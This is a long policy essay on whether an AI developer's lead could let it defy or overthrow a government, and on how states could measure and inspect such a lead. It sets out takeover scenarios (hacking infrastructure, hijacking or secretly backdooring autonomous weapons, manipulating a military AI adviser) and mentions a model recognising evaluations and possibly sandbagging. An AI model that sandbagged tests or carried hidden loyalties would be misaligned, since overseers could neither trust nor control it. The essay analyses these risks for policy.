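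Both companies have also found flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who did not specialise in that kind of cryptography, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000.

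The attack halves HAWK's effective key strength, so users would need keys twice as long for the same protection. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, about 67 million times less. The larger versions remain impractical to break. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that outsiders can easily check the result, because the attack takes only a few hours on a weakened version of the scheme. The attack gave Anthropic no power over anyone, since nobody was using HAWK yet. But it shows that a company with the right model can outdo years of expert review for less than one engineer's annual salary, and that any rival with an equally good model could do the same.

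The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 are more serious because they affect cryptography already in use. The companies withheld the details but said that the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and are not an immediate threat to the public. Newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not have these flaws. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information in one notice, but found no immediate and widespread threat in a joint statement with two other agencies. Both could be true if the attacks are expensive or work only against certain targets, but outsiders can't tell whether either is the case.

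A mathematical flaw in an algorithm may be more valuable to an attacker than a software bug. A maintainer can often fix a bug in days, but replacing a weak algorithm requires changing every system that relies on it. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying to finish that work by the first half of 2027, and many governments and banks will probably take longer. A company that had kept such a discovery secret might have been able to use it for years. But neither company could be sure it was the only one with such a discovery, and both reported what they had found.

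Being able to read a government's messages would not give a company control of that government. Britain read much of Germany's Enigma traffic during the Second World War and still needed years of fighting to win. Sabotage also has limits. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. It delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not make Iran give it up.

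Hacking would be more useful to a company that wanted to be left alone. Suppose a court ordered it to hand over a model, and it threatened to shut down hospitals and power stations if anyone enforced the order. Officials might back down, which would be resistance in its full sense. But the company would have to keep its access to those systems while thousands of people searched for the intrusion, and each attack would help them find it. Police could also still arrest the executives, and soldiers could occupy the data centres. To stop them, the company would need some force of its own.

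### Taking over autonomous forces

If a military replaced its soldiers with autonomous weapons, hackers could seize control of them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a small group with far better hacking tools than anyone else breaks into many of these weapons at once, disables some and uses the rest. This seems less implausible if one company's AI designed most of the weapons in a hurry and reused the same software than if the army has hundreds of different systems, because a few flaws would give attackers access to many weapons. The attackers wouldn't need to control the whole force. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

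A company that supplied the AI could have trained a secret loyalty into the weapons before the military bought them, so it might not have to hack anything. The danger could also come from inside the government, if the designers made the weapons put a president's orders above the law.

At present, anyone planning a coup has to persuade soldiers to take part. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent troops into Moscow, but members of the elite Alpha Group refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Forethought argues that mature democracies rarely face military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect one another to do the same. A soldier who doubts that his comrades will join a coup has good reason to stay out of it.

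Soldiers do not always refuse orders to act against civilians. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. This forced the leadership to find someone else to give the order, but it did not save the protesters, because other commanders obeyed. Amodei thinks trained soldiers are more likely than a fully automated drone army to object to an illegal order. In March 2026 he warned that one person could end up commanding ten million drones, according to Business Today's *'Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army'* (2026).

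Engineers could also try to train the weapons to refuse illegal orders. Forethought recommends this, but expects militaries to be reluctant to let machines judge whether an order is lawful. Even if militaries agreed, the protection would be limited, because drones running the same model would probably all make the same decision, whereas soldiers each decide for themselves. Anyone who found a wording that made one drone obey an illegal order could use it on the others.

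No military is yet automated enough for this to happen. In October 2025, Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Ukraine had tens of thousands of drones on its front lines, but people controlled most of them remotely and the drones did not really work together. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) describes "drone walls" of thousands of increasingly AI-controlled machines. The two accounts may differ partly because they are eight months apart, and partly because they may count different things as AI control. A drone can use AI to recognise a target or steer through jamming even if a person decided to launch it. Warships have had automated missile defences since the 1980s, but Scharre says crews have seldom used them in automatic mode during conflicts.

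This gives governments some control over the risk. However large its lead, a developer cannot take over an autonomous army until a state has built one. The state could keep people in charge of enough units to stop the autonomous ones, or buy from several suppliers. But Scharre also expects rivals' faster weapons to pressure militaries to remove people from decisions. A government that had decided to keep its soldiers might change its mind during a war, when it would have the least time to check what it was buying.

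### Building a private force

A company might instead build its own weapons. Forethought imagines one that automates AI research, then most other work, and uses the profits to build factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of small drones. The drones only have to paralyse the government, so the company would not need a force as large as the US military.

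Today, building a private military force would take many people a long time, and some of them would reveal it. Forethought worries that robots would do the work instead. Officials could still see the factories, because a large plant needs land, electricity and deliveries, but they might have no evidence that the owner of a legal robot factory meant to make weapons there. Private industrial capacity on that scale could therefore be dangerous before it produced any weapons.

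Amodei's ten-million-drone army would take Ukraine's whole drone industry about a year to build. Ferguson reports that Ukraine makes 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day and expects to make about ten million in 2026. Ferguson estimates that Chinese manufacturers will make 8 to 15 million. The Pentagon's December 2025 plan was for 300,000 by 2027, which is 15 to 30 days of Ukrainian output.

These figures count against the view that better AI quickly becomes better weapons. The United States has most of the leading AI developers, yet Ferguson says that it went to war with Iran in 2026 without a large force of AI-enabled drones or defences against them. He also blames this shortage for what he calls an American defeat, but that claim is much more disputable because wars are lost for many reasons. The shortage is good evidence that software does not turn into hardware on its own. It is weaker evidence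 about future AI that could design and run weapons factories, because the Pentagon had no such AI.

Ukraine also has constant feedback from combat, which money cannot easily buy. Its drone makers work directly with combat units and change their designs within weeks as the enemy adapts. A company preparing in secret would have only simulations and its own test ranges, and might discover in the first hours of fighting that its drones did not work against jamming. Ferguson lists four things that will decide military power: access to training data from real wars, drone manufacturing, AI capability, and the ability of governments and armies to use them.

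Most AI developers have only one of the four. They write software and rent much of their computing from other companies, and they would have to buy motors, batteries and explosives from suppliers who could refuse or call the police. The main exception is Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns rockets and the largest satellite network, and which bought his AI developer, xAI, in February 2026. Musk also runs Tesla, which has car factories and is developing humanoid robots. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stronger models, but SpaceX would need to acquire far less to turn a lead into physical power. A threshold based only on the quality of a company's AI would therefore rank these companies in the wrong order.

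### Starlink, and what dependence looks like

SpaceX also provides the clearest recent example of an army depending on a private company. In February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, a Ukrainian minister asked Musk on Twitter to provide Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and Musk switched it on in Ukraine. Ukrainian units soon used it to coordinate artillery, fly drones and talk to their commanders. SpaceX owned the satellites, made the terminals and decided where the service worked.

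In September 2022, Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend Starlink coverage to Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, so that it could attack the Russian fleet with drone boats. Musk refused. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage to stop the attack, then corrected himself, because the service had not been active there. Musk confirmed the refusal and said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in "a major act of war". He later added that American sanctions barred him from providing service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president.

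In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones. The most serious allegation, reported by Reuters in July 2025, is that Musk ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in autumn 2022, which left troops without communications. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, so this episode deserves less weight than the two that the company's leaders confirmed.

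Ukraine could do very little about this because it had no legal authority over SpaceX and no other network of comparable size. Poland, which was paying about $50 million a year for Ukraine's service, warned in March 2025 that it would look elsewhere if SpaceX proved unreliable. But Eutelsat, the obvious European alternative, had only about a tenth as many satellites. Ukraine's case had gone beyond dependence to resistance, because Ukraine could not compel SpaceX to do anything.

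The US government was in a much stronger position. SpaceX needs government licences to launch rockets and use radio frequencies, and it earns a lot of money from government contracts. In June 2023, the Pentagon signed a contract to pay for Starlink in Ukraine, which set agreed terms for a service Musk had been providing as a favour. Even so, the government could not easily do without SpaceX. During a quarrel in June 2025, President Trump threatened to cancel Musk's contracts, and Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts but withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed the contracts and found most of them too important to cancel.

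SpaceX did not need to own a weapon or want to rule anyone to gain this power. With the same satellites, it reached resistance against one state and dependence against another, so a company's level depends on which government is trying to control it. Any threshold set in American law would protect Americans first. Allies that bought the same AI could be in Ukraine's position long before a company reached that threshold.

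An AI supplier could influence officers' decisions in a way that a satellite company can't, because officers may come to rely on its AI's judgement. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most of a military uses the same AI adviser because it is better than the alternatives. During a coup, hackers make it tell every officer at once that the plotters have broad support and have already won. The soldiers are all human, but each now believes that resisting is pointless. This would undo the protection that comes from soldiers expecting one another to refuse.

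A military can replace an AI model more easily than a satellite network as long as rival developers' models are nearly as good, as the Pentagon's switch to OpenAI suggests. Moving military software to a new model still takes longer than signing a contract. If one developer were years ahead, the military would have no better alternative to that developer's model than Ukraine had to Starlink.

### How long the lead would have to last

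Amodei gives the best-known estimate, comparing a three-year lead to Marines facing medieval swordsmen, but he does not show how he arrived at three years. Swordsmen of about 1400 were some 540 years behind the Marines of 1944. For a three-year lead to equal that gap, military technology would have to advance about 180 times as fast as it did between those dates.

Pruet and colleagues consider a milder case in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster, so a three-year lead would equal 30 years of ordinary progress. A 30-year advantage can be decisive, as Kokotajlo argued from the history of warships, but it is far smaller than one of five centuries. A one-year lead would equal ten years of ordinary progress, and many armies have beaten opponents whose equipment was ten years newer.

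Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more modest comparison in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), arguing that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had one of the world's largest armies, but it lost more than 3,000 tanks while the coalition lost 31. He attributed this to better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft, all of which Iraq could understand.

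The Gulf War shows how a moderate technological gap can produce a lopsided result, but technology was not the only cause. The military scholar Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that the coalition's equipment was so effective because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes, such as digging poor defensive positions and posting too few lookouts. A more skilful army with the same tanks would have done better. The coalition had also spent years building its weapons and training people to use them, and then took more than five months to move them to the Gulf. A developer with a new design would be at the beginning of that process.

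Scharre's timetable is much slower. He told 80,000 Hours that war might take several decades to become too fast for people to control, and that swarms of cooperating drones would probably arrive over a similar period. In most military revolutions, he said, working out how to use a technology has mattered more than getting it first. In 1940, for example, France had tanks as good as many of Germany's, but Germany used its tanks better. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made a similar point to Pruet and colleagues when he compared the military to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

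Slow military adoption of AI is less reassuring when a company faces its own government than when two armies face each other, because the company would not need to persuade admirals, rewrite doctrine or wait for a budget. If a state took ten years to adopt AI that a developer used on the day it was ready, the state could fall far behind even though it was allowed to buy the same model. Scharre's estimate of decades also predates Mythos Preview and applies to physical warfare, whereas the hacking results of 2026 suggest a timescale of months.

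The estimates disagree partly because they cover different stages of the same process. Aschenbrenner and Amodei focus mostly on how quickly AI could invent better weapons, while Scharre focuses on how quickly armies could use them. Turning a lead into a drone force requires designing the drones, manufacturing them and training an army to use them. If AI cut the design stage from five years to six months but factories and training still took three years, the whole project would take three and a half years instead of eight. Rivals would have most of that time to catch up. The estimates of one to three years are therefore plausible for a leader that already has factories, but too short for a developer that has only data centres.

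Nuclear weapons make it harder still for a lead to become global dominance. A country with undetectable submarines can retaliate even after losing every battle on land. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence might overcome this with sensors that locate submarines and drones that sabotage missiles. Pruet and colleagues take the possibility seriously, because three NATO countries and Russia rely on submarines for deterrence and scientists are already using AI to look for materials that could make better detectors. They report no confirmed breakthrough. Even working detectors would have to be deployed in large numbers across the oceans to be useful.

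But nuclear weapons would do little to protect a government from a company on its own territory. A president could not credibly threaten a nuclear strike on a data centre in Virginia. If the company seized the government, it might also gain control of the arsenal, which would deter other nuclear powers from intervening. Nuclear deterrence is therefore a strong objection to the claim that a small lead would let a developer rule the world, but it gives little reason to doubt that the developer could defy or overthrow the state it operates in.

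## How the lead could be measured

From August to October 2026, staff from the evaluator METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic estimating how fast the company was improving its models. They concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, but said they would not be surprised if the true multiple was nearer 1.3 or 3. Few outsiders, if any, have had a closer look at a frontier developer, so a legal threshold should rely on several measurements and allow for each being rough.

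Seven measures look useful: the lag in months between the leader and the next developer, the time horizon of the leader's models, the speed of its AI research, the gap between its internal and public models, its computing power, its ability to attack the best available defence, and the time a government would need to replace it as a supplier. Outsiders can estimate some of these, but the leader holds nearly all the data on the others.

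### Lag in months

Anyone can estimate the lead from public test scores, which put the top companies within a few months of each other. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most tests saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models get almost everything right. Differences between models are then harder to see. Suppose one model is two units ahead of another on a logistic scale, an S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for test scores. On a test at the weaker model's level, the two would score 50% and 88%. On a test three units easier, they would score 95% and 99%, and the same lead would be easy to miss.

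Ho and colleagues partly solve this problem by combining results from many tests to place every model and test on one scale. Epoch AI uses this method to build its capabilities index. The index still needs some tests that the best model fails, and it can include only models that someone has tested, so it leaves out most internal models.

A model may also recognise a test. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest restricted model, considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Those tests measured the model's behaviour, not its ability, but a model that can recognise a test could also score badly on purpose, either because its developer trained it to or for reasons of its own.

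Another measure is pretraining loss, which developers rarely publish. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to each piece that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the company's loss record on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wanted developers to adopt loss as a shared measure for safety standards, and conceded that publishing the record would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

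OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). By the formula above, the typical probability the models gave to the right answer rose from 37% to 47%. In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

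Loss has two weaknesses as a measure of lag: it depends on the text used, and OpenAI measured it on its own code. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied with his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but the lag can be calculated from the two curves only if both companies used the same text. An inspector could avoid this problem by running every developer's models on the same secret collection of text.

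The other weakness, which is harder to fix, is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

### Time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR can measure any model it can use, so outsiders have good data on released models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found the 3.6-month doubling time. It also reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

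The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours. The range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's older tasks had become almost too easy to measure the model. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

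At the current doubling time, a factor of 2.3 equals more than four months of progress, which is longer than the lag between the top companies. This matters less when comparing two developers on the same tasks, because an error in the human times would shift both horizons by a similar amount. A threshold should therefore use the ratio between two horizons rather than a number of hours.

Time horizons also leave out work that can't be marked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI tests and its staff judged none of the tests useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. The extrapolated horizons at 80% success were 33 times OpenAI's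 and 41 times Google's. Naam was checking a forecast, not METR's measurements, but a gap that large is a good reason not to treat a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of any kind of work. A time horizon would probably reveal a lead in hacking well before a lead in strategy, because it is easy to check whether an attacker got in, while a military plan has no checkable result until a war starts.

### The speed of AI research

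A developer's research speed helps predict whether its lead will grow, but almost all the evidence about that speed is inside the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied on internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR gave the survey little weight. In May, METR (2026) criticised its sample size, question framing and lack of detail, and added that people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

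The autumn investigation had much better material. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews with staff and internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR mainly used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, and estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the ratio was 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

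Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes forecasts, estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. An official would most want to know these things, because a bottleneck could stop a lead from growing.

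A doubling in the pace of progress may mean a much larger change inside the company. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, estimates the size of that change in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through both more computing and better methods. If computing grows at its old rate, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double (three times if they used to supply half the growth). Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of labour. Cotra squares a range of two to three to get a four- to ninefold speed-up in labour, then raises it to perhaps tenfold because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate a speed-up of about twelvefold.

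So the same company could truthfully report a speed-up of two or of ten. Anthropic's safety policy uses the measure that gives the smaller number. Its threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. A law would have to be as specific, or developers would report whichever number suited them.

### The gap between internal and public models

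A developer's lead over its closest rival equals its lead in public models, plus the gap between its own internal and public models, minus the same gap at the rival. If a company's public model is two months ahead and its internal model is five months ahead of its public one, it could be seven months ahead of a rival with no better internal model. If the rival's internal model is also five months ahead of its public one, the lead is still two months. Outsiders usually know only the lead in public models.

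There are signs that the hidden gaps have become large. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Because this is a news report and not a test result, it supports an inspection more than any particular estimate of the gap.

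The data METR published suggest a smaller gap. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) notes that two unnamed internal models on METR's graph have the same dates as public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress. But Anthropic decided what METR could disclose, and the graph stops in October. Even small gaps can change what outsiders conclude. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that the public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no faster trend afterwards, and that the internal models rule this out.

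A simpler version of this measure would count the days between when a company's staff start using a model and when anyone outside the company can. Inspectors could get both dates from the company's logs. The count would measure how long the company had exclusive access, but not what it did with that access.

### Computing power

Computing power appeals to governments as a measure because chipmakers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers all keep records of it, so officials don't have to rely on the developer. But Kaplan's figures suggest that it would be a poor measure on its own. He disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Epoch AI had estimated that xAI's Grok-3 passed that level in February 2025, and that about 30 models would have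 done so by the start of 2027.

An official relying on outside estimates might have thought that Anthropic's strength came from enormous training runs, when it came largely from better algorithms. A testing law with a threshold of 10^26 training operations would have missed some of the best models in the world. Amodei's proposal for compulsory testing also uses a training compute threshold, which would have to be low and probably fall every year.

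Total computing power is still worth tracking. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company with more chips can run more experiments and more copies of its model. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reckons that companies run their own AI with something like 10,000 times more computing power than an ordinary user. The figure is loose, but a gap like this is why two parties with the same model can have very different power. An inspector would need to know how a developer divides its chips between customers, training and research. METR had planned to check how much of Anthropic's computing power went to safety and how much to capabilities, but Anthropic dropped this check partway through.

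### Attack against defence, and time to replace the supplier

An attacking model is dangerous only if the defence is weaker. A proper test would have a developer's newest internal model attack a network protected by the best AI defence on sale and a human security team, which the AI Security Institute's tests did not have. The developer has the model and the government has realistic copies of its own networks, so neither can run the test alone.

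The result depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of getting in at least once in 50 independent attempts. If defenders notice one failed attempt in five and lock the attacker out for good, the chance falls to about 21%. A test should therefore report both how often the attack worked and how often the defenders noticed it. The test would still miss an important danger if the developer knew of a secret flaw in software that the test network didn't use.

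Government departments have the data on how long it would take to replace a supplier. The Pentagon set a 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products, but that doesn't show how long replacing them would take. A better method would be to move one military unit to another company's model and time how long the unit takes to work as well as it did before. If it never does, the state has to wait for the rival to catch up, and the lag between the companies becomes part of the replacement time. Replacement time is the most direct measure of dependence, but it can't reveal the lead of a company that sells nothing to the state.

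### An invented developer

Suppose a developer called Halden has the readings below. Every number in the table is illustrative, and no government uses these thresholds.

| Measure | Halden's reading | Would trigger closer inspection | Would support a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag of the next developer, comparing internal models | 5 months | 3 months | 12 months: resistance, if no rival could supply the state |
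| Time horizon, as a multiple of the next developer's | 2.6 | 2 | 10: resistance, on the same condition |
| Speed of AI research, compared with its own earlier rate | 2.2 times | 2 times | None on its own |
| Time that staff have the best model to themselves | 4 months | 2 months | 6 months, if the company also refuses the regulator a copy: resistance |
| Share of the five largest developers' computing power | 25% | 35% | 60%, at sites the state could not shut down: superiority |
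| Attacks that succeed against the best available defence | 20% | 10% | 80% against essential services: resistance. 80% against autonomous forces: superiority |
| Time the state needs to replace Halden's models | 7 months | 3 months | 6 months: dependence |

Halden exceeds the threshold for inspection on every measure except computing power. Only its replacement time is long enough for a finding, so officials would conclude that the state depends on Halden and start paying for a second supplier. They would not yet have grounds to say that the state could not compel Halden.

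Inspectors can check the first two rows against each other. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a five-month lag implies a horizon ratio of 2.6, which matches Halden's. If the ratio had been six, inspectors would have reason to ask whether Halden was understating its lag or had stopped improving at the usual rate.

Averaging the rows would be a mistake. If Halden's success rate against hospitals and power stations jumped to 85% and nothing else changed, its average would rise only a little, but Halden might be able to frighten officials out of enforcing a court order. Long lags and high horizons also cannot establish superiority without some means of using force, which is why the two readings that support a finding of superiority involve weapons or sites beyond the state's reach.

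The inspection lines are low because inspection takes time. METR's work at Anthropic took eleven weeks. In that time, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of 1.6. At twice that speed it grows by a factor of 2.7, so Halden could be well past a line before the inspectors finished their report.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Both of METR's alarming results from November have more ordinary explanations. nostalgebraist (2026) argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models that reason before answering, and that Anthropic's twofold speed-up in late 2025 may be the same change arriving later. On this view, Anthropic was catching up with a technique, and AI that does research had little to do with the speed-up. The ratio of 1.4 for all developers fits this reading fairly well. METR attributes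 most of the speed-up to AI, but Anthropic redacted some of the evidence METR relied on, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, has a similar explanation for OpenAI's falling loss. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. OpenAI's own figures are consistent with this. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08, about as much as METR's fitted line shows for the whole period from late 2022 to February 2026. METR offered a further hypothesis on 5 December. Models differ in how well they use extra written reasoning, which may be why loss broke its trend when broader indexes did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

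These explanations matter mostly for forecasts. A developer that catches up after two bad years may still take the lead, but there is less reason to expect it to keep accelerating.

False alarms would be common even with good tests, because dangerous leads are rare. Suppose one developer in fifty has such a lead, and a test flags nine in ten of those developers but also one in ten of the others. Only about 16% of alarms would be real. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flagged the developer, the figure would rise to 62%. That is easily enough to justify an inspection, but far too low to justify taking over a company. Real measures would do worse, because many draw on the same tests and company data.

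Anthropic's reports from August may show a missed alarm. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models. Anthropic had set the threshold, collected the data and decided when the threshold was met.

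### Who has a reason to mislead, and who should inspect

A developer that feared a government takeover could hide its lead by handing over an older version of its model for testing, describing internal use as research, or redacting evidence of how fast it was progressing. Anthropic says it redacted material because it could help other developers. That explanation is credible, but Anthropic would give the same one if it were hiding a lead, so it isn't evidence either way.

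Developers also have motives to exaggerate their lead, since an apparent lead attracts investors, engineers and government contracts. A securities filing is better evidence than an interview because a company can face lawsuits if it misleads investors by overstating or understating its lead. Developers will also adjust their work to whatever the law measures. As Lorica notes, Anthropic warned that a limit on pretraining loss would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

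Voluntary inspection has already proved limited. On 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish office, refused to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted METR report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. It took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. But one team member had discussed a job there and declined an offer, and METR had a colleague review that person's work. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing access.

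Anthropic's concern about rivals is a good argument against publishing its methods, but a weak one against showing them to officials bound to secrecy. Inspectors could read the data on the company's premises, as METR's staff did, and the law could bar inspectors from working for a competitor for some years. They would need a list of every model the company's staff had used, the right to test the newest one themselves, and private interviews with employees. In the United States, Congress could start sooner by subpoenaing Anthropic, which the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed and Mowshowitz supports.

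The inspectors' findings should go to more than one branch of government. If they went only to the president, he alone would know which company was worth seizing, and he could exaggerate the danger or ignore it. A legislative committee with access to the full evidence could challenge him, and a court could decide whether the findings justified stronger measures. Independent groups such as METR could publish the conclusions, and the law could let them say when a redaction had removed something important.

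If a developer defied a court by turning the inspectors away and faced no consequences, it would already have reached resistance, regardless of the other measurements.

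## When governments have taken over dangerous private power before

In 1858 Britain took control of India and a very large army from the East India Company. In 1946 the United States made the federal government the only owner of the material for atomic bombs. After the First World War the US Navy tried to keep control of the country's radio stations and failed. In each case the government had to decide whether private owners could hold something of great military importance, but it did not base that decision on how far ahead a company was.

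### The East India Company

The East India Company began in 1600 as a trading business with a few guards at its warehouses. Its forces grew from the 1740s, when Britain and France were fighting each other in India. By the early nineteenth century it had 250,000 soldiers, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*, which is commonly estimated to be about twice the size of the British Army then. NIOS, India's open-schooling institute, gives about 200,000 for 1824, but on either count the Company had a larger army than most states. By the mid-1850s it governed two-thirds of the subcontinent.

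Parliament let the Company keep this army for decades. Britain had a financial reason to be patient, because customs duties on the Company's imports had once supplied a tenth of the government's revenue. Parliament tightened its supervision mainly in response to misrule and to financial crises, some of which ended in government bail-outs. In 1784 it set up a Board of Control to oversee the Company's political decisions. In 1833 it ended the Company's trading business and left the Company holding its territories in trust for the Crown, an arrangement it renewed in 1853. Banglapedia's *India Act, 1858* describes the Company of 1853 as "a shadow of its former self".

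The Company's army posed little threat to Britain. It was thousands of miles away, most of its soldiers were Indian, and British Army regiments served alongside it. The Company also needed Parliament to renew its right to govern. Although Britain depended on the Company to run India, the Company could not have resisted an Act of Parliament.

In 1857 most of the Indian troops in the largest of the East India Company's three armies mutinied. The traditional explanation is that new cartridges, greased with cow and pig fat, offended Hindus and Muslims. David (2001) concludes in *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny* that grievances about military service mattered more. Indian rulers and thousands of civilians joined the soldiers, and the rebellion came close to ending British power in India.

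Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, asked Parliament to take over in February 1858, while the fighting continued. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he insisted that he did not blame the Company for any "delinquency". He objected to what people called the double government. The directors answered to stockholders, many of whom knew nothing about India, and important letters crossed London between the directors and the Board until both agreed on the wording. He admitted that this system had survived because "no great events have called on Parliament to reconsider it". Thomas Baring, who opposed the timing of the bill, asked ministers whether the Company had obstructed any of their measures.

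Palmerston needed votes, so his politeness about the Company isn't strong evidence of what he thought. The timing is better evidence, since Parliament tolerated a huge private army for more than half a century, then took it over within fifteen months of its mutiny. Osborne's *East India Company rule in India ends* gives the usual explanation, that the rebellion convinced the government that direct rule would be safer. Parliament acted much more because the private army had visibly failed than because it was large. Decades of supervision had also made the change easier. Palmerston's government fell later that month, but Hansard records that leading opponents of his bill supported a transfer once they were in office.

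*An Act for the better Government of India*, which the UK Parliament passed on 2 August 1858, transferred the East India Company's territories, property and contracts to the Crown. The Company's soldiers began serving the Crown on the same pay and terms, and its London staff moved to a new government department. Its directors chose seven of the fifteen members of the council that advised the new minister. Shareholders kept their stock and dividends, and Indian taxpayers paid those dividends and the Company's debts. If the government ordered a war in India, it had to tell Parliament within about three months.

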